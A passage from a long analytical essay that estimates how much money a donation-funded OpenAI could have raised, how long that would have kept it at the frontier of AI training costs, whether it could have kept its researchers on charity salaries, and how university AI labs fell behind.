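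Altman's $200 billion figure is a poor answer to Molo's question. It is what the foundation's shares were worth in 2026, after seven years of commercial growth, and the foundation can spend it only by selling shares or borrowing against them. In 2019 the laboratory needed money for salaries and computers. The $50 million that Altman and Brockman had raised is a more useful figure. Altman testified that it was nowhere near enough, and that OpenAI needed hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

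Sutskever said that the search for donations had some "reasonable success", but that the founders agreed to become a for-profit. He compared the effect of more computing to the difference between an ant and a cat, and added, "If there's no funding, there is no big computer." Scott said that OpenAI had wanted "very capital-intensive projects", such as giant data centres. Both men described how much compute OpenAI wanted, but neither estimated how much of it donors would have paid for.

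Karan Girotra, a Cornell Tech professor who studies operations and innovation, told O'Brien that it is possible to build big things with nonprofit money alone. He was speaking generally and gave no figure for OpenAI. He added that uncertainty about AI made OpenAI a risky investment in its early years, whereas investors now put money into something they know works. This suggests why donors mattered most at the beginning, when the sums were small and few investors would take the risk. By the time the technology clearly worked, developing it cost far more than donors were used to giving.

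Most of the witnesses who thought investors necessary had gained from them. Sutskever's OpenAI shares were worth about $7 billion and Brockman's about $30 billion. WIRED reported that Microsoft had made $9.5 billion in sales from OpenAI by March 2025. Altman has said he holds no direct stake, but he has an indirect one through the start-up investor Y Combinator. He also owns shares in several companies that do business with OpenAI, including about $600 million in the payments firm Stripe. Musk had the opposite interest, since he was suing OpenAI while running a competitor. His 2018 demand for "billions per year" is more credible because it hurts the case he later brought.

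The private estimates of 2017 deserve more weight than the testimony, because the founders made them before anyone held shares. Even so, in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had been driving their decisions. Yet two days later they were the ones who thought donors might give hundreds of millions. They may have been trying to keep Musk's support, but they were also arguing against their own financial interest.

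### Low, middle and high

The scenarios below give yearly averages for 2019 to 2023. They include cash gifts and grants, and the money OpenAI would have saved through free or discounted computing.

| Scenario | Dollars a year | Total over five years | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $50 million | $250 million | Donors and cloud companies carry on much as before |
| Middle | $150 million | $750 million | OpenAI rules out investors and runs a successful appeal |
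| High | $500 million | $2.5 billion | Someone gives a fortune, or a government adopts the laboratory |

The low scenario is based on what OpenAI received in 2018 and 2019, which was $30 million to $34 million a year, excluding the late payment of the 2017 pledge. Computing discounts on the scale of Microsoft's 2016 offer would add roughly $17 million. OpenAI would have had less cash than it spent in 2018, so it would have had to shrink or rely more on donated machines. It could have raised less if donors had lost interest after the board refused to create the company.

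The middle scenario starts with the same $50 million. Karnofsky's possible $100 million, spread over three years, would add about $33 million a year. The first-round investors, who put in a little over $100 million, might have donated a similar amount over the same period, adding about another $33 million a year. This assumption is generous, because as donors they would have given up a possible return of up to 100 times their money. Corporate sponsors and larger computing discounts would have to supply the remaining $35 million or so. After three years, OpenAI would have needed new gifts to replace the ones that ran out, and good results might have attracted them. Over five years the total matches Brockman and Sutskever's "hundreds of millions", but no donor is known to have promised any of the additional money.

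The high scenario is conjecture. Some charities, such as HHMI and Wellcome, do spend this much on science, and large windfalls happen. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI and other technologies, tokens worth roughly $650 million when it sold them. A gift of that size would have covered about a quarter of the high scenario's five-year total, so OpenAI would have needed several such donors, or one willing to give on the scale of Howard Hughes. None is known to have offered.

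On this evidence, OpenAI could probably have raised between the low and middle figures, perhaps $100 million a year. That is about twice what its laboratory cost to run in 2018. Between 2019 and early 2023, Microsoft alone agreed to invest $13 billion, more than five times the total in the high scenario.

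## How long would that money have kept it at the frontier?

With about $100 million a year, OpenAI could probably have trained the best language model of 2020 but not the best one of 2023. When it fell behind would have depended mainly on how fast the cost of frontier work rose, and the founders' forecasts of that cost were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

### Forecasts from 2017 to 2019

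In July 2017 Sutskever asked for money to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. In a plan printed in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he estimated that the equipment would cost $12 million or less and that running costs for the next year would be $5 million to $6 million. He thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware.

His total was low because he expected AI hardware to speed up tenfold a year for four to five years, or at least 10,000 times in all. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that performance per dollar actually grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, excluding one-off gains from less precise arithmetic. Over four years that comes to less than a factor of four, so developers who wanted far more computing had to get most of the increase by spending more.

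Even the $12 million figure was soon out of date. It works out at about $2,700 per extra GPU, so Sutskever was probably counting on consumer-grade cards. By March 2018, as Zilis told Musk, Nvidia had changed its terms of service, forcing companies to use its data-centre chips, which cost several times as much.

Musk made the opposite mistake and overestimated how much OpenAI needed at the time. In December 2018 he demanded "billions per year immediately" and said several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough. But OpenAI built GPT-3 and ChatGPT with less than that, and it lost about $540 million in all of 2022, according to press reports. Its spending did reach billions per year later. In 2024 it spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the cost and progress of AI.

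OpenAI's 2019 estimate of about $10 billion in total, for staff as well as compute, also proved far too low. The technology site TechSpot reported that the company spent $7.8 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.2 billion in 2025. Brockman testified in 2026 that the company planned to spend $50 billion on computing that year alone, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Elon Musk sought $80B for Mars colonization, OpenAI president says in trial*. A donation-funded laboratory would therefore have had more time than Musk allowed it, but would then have faced costs far above what the founders had planned for.

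### What the models cost

There are two common ways to price a training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate how much value the chips lose during the run, then add the cost of electricity. This suits a company that owns its machines. The other way is to multiply the hours of chip time by the hourly rental price, which on average gives a figure about twice as high. A donation-funded OpenAI would have rented most of its computing, so the table uses rental prices.

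| Model | Released | Estimated cost of the final training run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Tens of thousands of dollars |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | $4.4 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $80 million |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $400 million |

The GPT-3 figure is based on the training compute reported in OpenAI's paper on the model, 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A GPU at the time could sustain about 30 trillion operations a second and rented for roughly $1.50 an hour, so the run took about 2.9 million GPU-hours. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate $40 million by their own method, and doubling that gives the rental figure.

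The cost estimate for GPT-4.5 is much less certain. Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The middle values give a cost of about $400 million, but the extremes give $130 million and $1.2 billion.

Since then the largest runs have grown more slowly. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and training still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch's estimates up to July 2026, puts the most expensive known run at about ten times the cost of GPT-4's.

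Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cost of training a frontier model grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90 percent interval from 2.0 to 2.9. They fitted this trend to 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most compute when it came out. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a higher factor of 3.5 a year, which fits its estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and that compute per dollar has recently grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Poleg's tenfold rise since GPT-4 implies a factor of only about 2.0 a year.

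OpenAI's own accounts offer another check, and this one includes salaries. The nonprofit spent $51.5 million in 2018, nearly all of it on research. In 2025, OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development, so spending grew by a factor of 2.3 a year. That keeps 2.4 a reasonable middle estimate, though anything from 2 to 3.5 is defensible.

### Experiments, staff and users

The final training run is a small part of a frontier laboratory's spending. Of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024, only about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for smaller trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and models it never released. Serving users cost another $1.8 billion. Epoch took these totals from press reports on documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last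 months of the year. Epoch also had to guess how OpenAI had spread its research costs over time.

Like OpenAI, two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, used most of their research and training compute on work other than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) draws on the two companies' share-listing documents. Final runs took about 23 percent of this compute at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, compared with 10 percent at OpenAI.

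Earlier models seem to have needed less exploration. For models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimated that the total computing used to develop a model, including failed attempts, was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run. They estimated that research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of total development costs, including pay in company shares, which a charity could not have offered.

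Someone also has to buy the hardware. The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million, twenty times what Cottier and colleagues estimate for the training run itself. A lab can rent instead, but only if a cloud company is willing to buy the hardware first and expects enough paying customers afterwards. Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's profits gave it a reason to build hardware on this scale that it wouldn't have had if OpenAI had been a charity.

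### When each budget falls short

If staying at the frontier costs C a year at the start, and that cost multiplies by g every year, then after t years it is C × gᵗ. A fixed yearly budget B is enough until the cost reaches B, which happens after ln(B/C) / ln(g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Because of the logarithms, even a very large gift adds little time. With g at 2.4, a budget ten times as big lasts only 2.6 years longer. It lasts 3.3 years longer if g is 2, and 1.8 years longer if g is 3.5.

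Applying this to the funding scenarios requires an assumption about how much of its budget the laboratory could put into its biggest run. OpenAI probably spent about 60 percent of its money on compute in 2018. If it had kept to that share and used a third of its compute for the final run of one flagship model a year, the run would have taken a fifth of the budget. The table starts from GPT-3's cost of $4.4 million in June 2020. The second row shows the sum OpenAI could most plausibly have raised.

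| Yearly budget | For the largest run | Falls behind at g = 2.4 | Falls behind at g = 3.5 | First major model out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million (low) | $10 million | Spring 2021 | Early 2021 | PaLM |
| $100 million (likely) | $20 million | Early 2022 | Summer 2021 | GPT-4 |
| $150 million (middle) | $30 million | Summer 2022 | End of 2021 | GPT-4 |
| $500 million (high) | $100 million | End of 2023 | End of 2022 | GPT-4.5 |

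PaLM, Google's April 2022 language model, used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, and its final training run probably cost somewhat more than $10 million at rental prices. If OpenAI had stayed a nonprofit lab, it might never have built GPT-4 or GPT-4.5, so here they represent whatever another developer would have built with similar money.

The one-fifth share is a guess, but the result doesn't depend much on it. If the laboratory had put twice as much into its largest run, each date at g = 2.4 would be only nine or ten months later. The table makes the high scenario look better than it was, because a laboratory with a total budget of $500 million would have been competing in 2024 with one that spent ten times as much on research and training compute alone.

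A stricter test would require the nonprofit to match all of OpenAI's spending. If that spending starts at $51.5 million in 2018 and g is 2.4, $100 million a year is too little by spring 2019, and $500 million a year is too little by early 2021. This test is probably too strict, because OpenAI was also paying for research on robots and video games, and from 2020 for a commercial product. A poorer lab could have dropped all of these to concentrate on language.

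To keep up on $50 million or $100 million, OpenAI would have had to abandon its best-known projects before GPT-2 appeared, or very soon after, and it might not have known to do so. Altman's December 2018 update to Musk began with a final Dota tournament and a series of robot-hand demonstrations, including a later attempt to mount two hands on two arms. Language came after these, with the hope that a model might write short stories and hold a decent conversation within a year. A shortage of money might have forced OpenAI to choose early, but it might equally have left several underfunded teams, each defending its own project.

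### The follower's lag

A lab that can't afford the frontier today can still reach the same level of capability later, because the cost of reaching it falls over time. Suppose this cost falls by a factor of h every year. If the leader spends F to reach a level today, reaching it L years later costs F/hᴸ. A follower with budget B can first afford that level when F/hᴸ = B, so it lags the leader by L = ln(F/B) / ln(h) years.

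A follower with $1 billion a year would trail a leader with OpenAI's $50 billion by 3.6 years if h is 3 and by 2.2 years if h is 6.

Part of the $50 billion pays for serving users, which a research laboratory wouldn't need to match. Serving users took up about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, projects that running its models will cost OpenAI $14.1 billion in 2026, or 28 percent of the $50 billion. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used at most 27 percent of its compute to serve customers in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Subtracting 28 percent leaves OpenAI $36 billion for research and training, which shortens the lag only slightly, to 3.3 or 2.0 years.

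Donations would have left OpenAI further behind than this. At $100 million a year, the lag behind a leader spending $36 billion is 5.4 years if h is 3 and 3.3 years if h is 6. At $500 million a year, it is 3.9 or 2.4 years. These figures slightly understate the lag, because the nonprofit's budget would also have had to cover salaries, while the $36 billion is for compute alone.

The value of h, which combines the effects of cheaper chips and better methods, is less certain than the budgets. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024 that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of language performance about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. Together with chips that improve by a factor of 1.4 a year, this gives an h of about 4, with a range of 2.5 to 7.5. The estimate is based on models released up to 2023, and progress since then may have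 been faster.

A follower whose budget stays flat also falls further behind each year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. If h is also 3, the follower needs two years to match each year of progress at the frontier. If h is 6, it needs about 1.6 years. To keep its lag constant, its income would have to grow as fast as the leader's, and no charity has tripled its donations every year for long.

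The leaders may not keep growing this fast for long either. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, more slowly than the leading developers' demand. Total investment in AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI says that speeding up the supply would take dramatic economic changes. If the leaders' growth slows, a nonprofit will fall behind more slowly too.

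### DeepSeek and other close followers

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory financed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, is the best-known case of a cheap follower. It estimated that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost $5.6 million, or about 2.8 million GPU-hours at $2 each. DeepSeek noted that this sum excludes earlier research and experiments, and the laboratory could use thousands of GPUs that it or High-Flyer had already bought. The $5.6 million is therefore comparable with the figures for final runs above, but far below the cost of running DeepSeek.

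V3 did better on most tests than the original GPT-4, whose training run had cost about $80 million at rental prices 21 months earlier. That implies an h of at least 4.6, within the range derived from Ho's work.

The follower formula is much worse at predicting how far behind such companies actually are. Many of them publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best of these on cybersecurity tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed models. Under the formula, a follower with a lag that short must spend at least 35 percent as much as the leader, even if h is 6. In the year to June 2025, Z.ai spent $216 million on research and training compute, between 2 and 4 percent of OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025. Its budget has probably grown since, but hardly enough to reach 35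 percent.

Other comparisons also suggest a short lag. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, only four months earlier. Epoch AI also found that the best open models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Test scores may understate the lag, because followers can tune their models to well-known tests, but that is unlikely to make a three-year lag look like six months.

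Denain and Wu offer a better explanation. If most of the leader's spending goes on finding out what works, a follower that learns what works can skip much of that spending. It can learn from papers, rumours and the behaviour of a rival's model, or just from knowing that something is possible. It can also train on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

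The accounts only partly support this. A follower that skips experiments should put more of its compute into final runs, and MiniMax appears to do so. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion because the data cover only three companies and have wide margins of error.

### Could a nonprofit have followed as closely?

In January 2018 Karpathy warned Musk that Google could copy whatever OpenAI published and use it on a larger scale, so open research might help Google "for free". But a poorly funded lab could also have benefited from other labs' published work, as OpenAI did when it based the first GPT on Google's transformer. In March 2022 DeepMind showed that developers had been building language models too large and training them on too little text. Its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla outperformed a DeepMind model four times its size that had used about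 the same compute. With that method, a nonprofit able to spend $20 million on one run could have trained something much better than GPT-3.

Cheaper methods would have shortened OpenAI's lag but would not have returned it to the frontier, because richer laboratories use the same methods and spend the savings on larger models.

After 2022 the leading companies published less about their methods. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's output, would have been awkward for a well-known American charity because the main commercial developers forbid customers to train competing models this way. But from 2023 a nonprofit OpenAI could have avoided the most expensive training run by starting from the open-weight models released by Meta and later by several Chinese companies. Some nonprofits have built models on a smaller scale, and their record is a more direct test of what donations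 can achieve.

MiniMax spent $141 million on research and training compute in the year to September 2025, about as much as the middle funding scenario would have provided for all of OpenAI's expenses. The likely budget of $100 million is less than either Chinese company spent on compute. Still, on this evidence, a donation-funded OpenAI that copied well could have been about a year behind the frontier in 2025, rather than the three to five years the formula gives for its budget. This is conjecture, because both companies also had investors and products, and could hire in China, where salaries are lower.

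A lab can follow closely only if another lab goes first and pays for the exploration. Without OpenAI's investors, there might have been less money at the frontier and so less to copy, though the nonprofit would also have had a smaller gap to close. In the formula, halving the leader's budget shortens the lag by about five months if h is 6 and by seven or eight months if h is 3. A follower also can't choose who leads, and in 2019 a poorer OpenAI would most likely have been following Google, the company its founders least wanted to win.

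## Could a nonprofit have kept its researchers?

A laboratory with $100 million a year would also have needed researchers who could use it to build good models, and Google and Facebook wanted to hire the same people. OpenAI's leaders saw this problem from the start. In May 2015, in his first email to Musk about the project, Altman proposed a nonprofit whose staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works".

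### What a charity may pay

American law sets no maximum salary at a charity. Pay must be reasonable, which means roughly what similar organisations, including companies, would pay for the same work. If directors with no personal interest approve a salary after checking it against such comparisons, and record their reasons, the tax authority has to show that the salary is too high. An insider who gets too much must return the excess and pay a 25 percent tax on it. Since 2018 a charity has also owed a 21 percent tax on pay above $1 million, at first mainly for its five best-paid employees. So OpenAI could probably have paid a researcher $5 million if Google was offering as much, but it would have owed an extra $840,000 in tax.

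A charity can't give its staff shares, so it has to pay them in cash, from the same budget that buys its computing. A start-up can offer a modest salary and a small part of the company, which takes no cash now and may be worth a fortune later.

OpenAI tried to get around this by offering shares in other companies. Its first offers, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, combined a salary of $175,000 with 0.25 percent of each batch of start-ups at Y Combinator, which Altman then ran. Altman liked that this upside would be "uncorrelated to what they build", because it would reduce conflicts of interest. By February 2016 new recruits got $175,000 and a bonus of about $125,000, which they could take in stock of Y Combinator or of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Brockman estimated that the Y Combinator stock might be worth $750,000 after eight years.

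That was a decent incentive, but it depended on Musk's and Altman's other businesses. By the end of March 2019, Musk had left OpenAI and Altman had stopped running Y Combinator.

### Salaries from 2016 to 2018

Charities must name their officers and best-paid employees on their tax returns. The returns that ProPublica collects give these figures, in thousands of dollars and excluding benefits.

| Name | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
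|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | 1,900 | 749 | 175 |
| Ian Goodfellow | 808 | not listed | not listed |
| Pieter Abbeel | 425 | 658 | not listed |
| John Schulman | 275 | 719 | 542 |
| Diederik Kingma | 173 | 546 | 385 |
| Greg Brockman | 175 | 264 | 175 |

Goodfellow had invented a widely used method of generating images, and Brockman called him the best person at Google Brain. In February 2016 Google was paying him $165,000 in cash and $600,000 a year in stock. Siviq shows that OpenAI paid him a base salary of $208,243 that year. The rest of his pay came to exactly $600,000, so OpenAI seems to have replaced his Google stock with an equal amount of cash. He stayed only about a year and returned to Google in 2017.

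Most of the staff earned far less. OpenAI spent $15.8 million on pay and benefits in 2017, according to its tax return. It had about 55 staff in the middle of that year, including some who weren't researchers, so the average was around $290,000. The New York Times reported in 2018, in an article reprinted by The Independent, that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock at large technology companies.

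In 2018 total pay stayed almost the same while the staff grew toward 100, so average pay must have fallen. Sutskever and Brockman each took $175,000 that year, perhaps because they expected to own part of the planned company, though that is a guess.

Brockman told Musk in January 2018, "We lose people on comp currently, but pretty much only on comp." This is good evidence that OpenAI lost some staff over pay, but he didn't say how many had left or who they were. He was also asking Musk to back a large expansion, so it suited him to name a problem that money could solve.

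The expansion would have made the problem much bigger. OpenAI had about 40 people at the beginning of 2017. That July, Sutskever wanted 200 by January 2020, and Brockman later set a target of 900. Even at the low average pay of 2018, employing 900 people would have cost about $140 million a year, before any spending on computing. But OpenAI never needed that many to produce its best-known work. The 2020 paper on GPT-3 has 31 authors, and OpenAI had about 375 employees in early 2023, just after it released ChatGPT.

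### Why people accepted less

Sutskever turned down $6 million a year from Google, WIRED reported from the 2026 trial. OpenAI paid him $2.8 million in total from 2016 to 2018, while Google would have paid $18 million. Facebook verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, another founding researcher, about $1.25 million a year, but he joined OpenAI on the founding team's terms of $275,000 and Y Combinator stock. He said "borderline crazy" offers had put him off, according to WIRED's 2016 article *Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free*.

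According to the same article, OpenAI instead offered research without products or quarterly earnings, and the freedom to share most of it. The founders knew that sharing research helped them hire. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short term "for recruitment purposes". Research in another field suggests that scientists do give up money for such freedom. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared the job offers each biologist had received, and found that employers who let them publish offered about 20 to 25 percent less. Most of OpenAI's founding researchers accepted much larger discounts.

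OpenAI used money as well as idealism to keep its founding team. On the day it launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team. The next day OpenAI raised every founding salary by $100,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore other offers. Musk's personal appeal mattered too. He testified that he had recruited Sutskever while Google's founders repeatedly tried to keep Sutskever at Google, according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. A nonprofit would have had to recruit without Musk after 2018.

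Some of the people OpenAI wanted to hire stayed in their existing jobs. In February 2016 Andrew Tulloch, who earned $800,000 a year at Facebook, was "very close to saying yes" but worried about the pay cut. He stayed at Facebook until 2023, then joined OpenAI, which could by then offer shares, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). He may have had other reasons for staying, but his case fits Brockman's complaint.

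### What the shares became worth

Brockman invested nothing to get his $30 billion stake in OpenAI, as Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake* (2026) reported from the trial. He had pledged $100,000 to the charity in 2015 but admitted he never gave it. Sutskever's $7 billion stake was worth more than 1,100 years of the salary Google had offered him.

The founders saw shares partly as payment for what they had given up. In August 2017, while they were arguing about how to divide a future company, Brockman pointed out that Sutskever had in effect contributed millions by leaving Google. By the end of 2018, Sutskever had given up about $15 million compared with Google's offer. His shares were eventually worth more than 400 times that amount.

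OpenAI now pays ordinary employees in shares on a scale no charity could match. In 2025 its stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee across about 4,000 people. That was 34 times the average at comparable technology companies in the year before they went public, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*. Paying just 100 people that much in cash would take $150 million a year, more than the nonprofit's likely total budget.

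Anthropic's staff have done well too. On 30 June 2026 its outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion on paper, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Dario Amodei, its chief executive, earned $384,167 as OpenAI's research director in 2018. He and Anthropic's six other founders now each plan to sell about $250 million of shares when the company goes public, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. They have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 percent of their shares, so even someone who wants to do good with their career might prefer working for a company that offers shares to working for a charity that pays only a salary.

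### Does more money keep people?

Even the largest known offers have not kept researchers for long. In 2025 Meta (formerly Facebook) offered Andrew Tulloch a package that could have reached $1.5 billion if he earned the top bonuses and the shares did very well. He refused, joined a few months later on undisclosed terms, and announced in September 2026 that he was leaving. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had delayed his departure until Meta launched its new models and assistant. Ruoming Pang reportedly got more than $200 million from Meta and left for OpenAI after seven months (*Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI*, Observer, 2026).

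In one year Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, according to Huxiu's *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (2026). In the same data, Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150 percent. Researchers there had typically stayed only 0.8 years, but that is to be expected at a company where most people are new.

Some researchers have quit over what their companies were doing. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser, left that October, partly because he found OpenAI's limits on publishing too restrictive. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, whom NDTV named as Jacob Coxon, resigned because he feared that Anthropic and its rivals were racing to build something nobody could control. NDTV reported that he gave up money by leaving before his shares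 vested.

These cases show that unhappiness with commercial labs can outweigh pay, but they are weak evidence that a nonprofit could have hired the same people to build models. Leike went to Anthropic, another company. Brundage planned to work at a nonprofit, but on policy. Sutskever said in a deposition that he left OpenAI because he "had a big new vision", according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. His new laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, sells nothing, which sounds close to what OpenAI offered in 2015, but it still needed investors and has raised more than $3 billion, according to The Next Web's *Ilya Sutskever discloses $7bn OpenAI stake during Musk-OpenAI litigation*.

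The evidence is better on which researchers move to industry than on why they move. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), by Roman Jurowetzki, Daniel Hain and colleagues, used publication records to follow AI researchers between universities and industry. Academics were more likely to move into industry if they worked on deep learning, the approach behind modern language models, or if other researchers cited their work often. A nonprofit building large models would have employed the kind of people companies were most likely to hire away. But publication records can't show whether people moved for pay, computing power or something else.

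### Would it have lost the people it needed?

OpenAI lost some people over pay while it was a nonprofit, and it would surely have lost more if it had stayed one. The evidence is mixed on whether it would have lost the people its results depended on, and any answer is an inference.

The language project did not depend on the highest salaries. Alec Radford, lead author on the first GPT paper, wasn't among the five best-paid employees on the 2018 tax return, so he can't have earned more than about $384,000 that year. The project also survived changes of staff. The first GPT paper had four authors, and only Radford and Sutskever also worked on the GPT-2 paper. OpenAI later built GPT-4 without several of GPT-3's leading authors, who had left to found Anthropic although they could have stayed for OpenAI's shares. A nonprofit could presumably have survived similar losses if a few people who understood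 the work remained and could train others.

If either Radford or Sutskever had left in 2018, the loss might have been serious. Both stayed until 2024, but from 2019 the company could give them shares, so no one can tell how long they would have stayed without any. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman accepted that continuing as a nonprofit would mean guaranteeing not to leave to do something else, but Brockman's private notes from that November suggest that such a guarantee might not have held. The staff's threat to follow Altman to Microsoft in November 2023 doesn't show whether researchers would have stayed at a nonprofit, because many of the staff owned shares that his dismissal had put at risk.

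OpenAI could have tried to keep a small core of researchers by paying them more. Raising the pay of 31 people, the number of authors on the GPT-3 paper, from $400,000 to $1 million each would have cost another $19 million a year. A laboratory with a $100 million budget might have spent about $60 million on compute. If the raises had come out of that money, the laboratory would have fallen behind about five months sooner, assuming frontier costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year. That seems worth accepting to keep a team that knew how to build GPT-3. But higher pay would not have given researchers more compute. Those who shared Sutskever's belief in very big computers might have left for Google's machines even if OpenAI had matched Google's salaries.

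### How much of the gap came from the boom?

Companies were paying researchers far more than OpenAI before anyone had made much money from chatbots. In 2015 and 2016, the known offers to Sutskever, Zaremba and Tulloch were roughly three to five times what OpenAI paid or offered them, not counting Y Combinator stock. Google and Facebook could already afford such offers from their advertising revenue, so a nonprofit would have faced a gap of that size even if ChatGPT had never existed.

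Most of the enormous sums came after ChatGPT's release. In October 2022, a month before it, Musk complained to Altman that OpenAI was worth $20 billion. At that price, the stakes Brockman and Sutskever held in 2026 would have been worth about $700 million and $160 million. Those are still fortunes, but over 97 percent of what the stakes were worth in 2026 came from the rise in OpenAI's value after that October. Huxiu's article argues that companies set pay for top researchers by what they would lose if a rival hired them, and can keep paying that much only while they have the cash. If so, pay would have risen more slowly with less money going into AI.

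OpenAI's commercial success helped start the boom, so it also helped create part of the pay gap that a nonprofit would supposedly have faced in 2025. How large a part depends on whether Google or someone else would soon have released a popular chatbot anyway. If the boom had come two or three years later, the nonprofit would have had more time to keep a core team on salaries of around $1 million. Letting its researchers publish would also have become an advantage once companies such as Google and Facebook, which published freely in 2016, began to keep their methods secret.

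## What happened to university AI labs?

University researchers have long worked under the conditions that a donation-funded OpenAI would have faced. They depend on grants and gifts, earn less than they would at Google, and publish most of what they find. Universities led AI research for decades before companies overtook them, so people who think a nonprofit OpenAI would have become marginal often cite universities as a precedent. The comparison is useful only if whatever held universities back would also have held OpenAI back.

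### Why a small cluster stopped being enough

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that "powerful ideas are produced by top people" and that massive clusters were worth having but mattered less. By June 2017 he had changed his mind. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that he thought universities could compete with Google only until researchers learned to combine hundreds of GPUs on one experiment.

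Suppose a university group has eight GPUs, a company has 800, and an experiment uses eight GPUs for a week. Under the old conditions, the company could run 100 such experiments while the university ran one, but it couldn't run a single experiment 100 times bigger.

When researchers spread one training run over many GPUs, each GPU works on a different part of the data. The GPUs then combine their corrections, and all of them start the next step from the same updated model. The connections between them must be very fast, or the GPUs spend their time waiting for one another. In 2017 Facebook trained an image-recognition model on 256 GPUs in about an hour, with almost no loss of efficiency. The same job would take an eight-GPU machine more than a day. The company in the example could now finish in a week an experiment that would take the university almost two years.

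In July Sutskever added that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. He argued that if an experiment takes longer, researchers struggle to keep everything in their heads and improve on it. A university could in theory leave its eight GPUs running for two years, but researchers can't develop a method if they can test it only once every two years.

Sutskever gave no data for his claim that 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and he made it while asking for ten times as many GPUs. OpenAI's best idea of the following year, the first GPT, didn't fit the claim. It took about a month to train on eight GPUs, so a well-equipped university group could have done it. GPT-3 fits much better, since its final run would have taken about 41 years on eight of the GPUs OpenAI used. Universities probably lost the ability to train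 the leading language models between 2018 and 2020, a little later than his email suggests.

### Who builds the largest models

A lab can be marginal because it no longer builds the largest models, other developers no longer use its ideas, or governments no longer listen to it. Universities are clearly marginal in the first sense.

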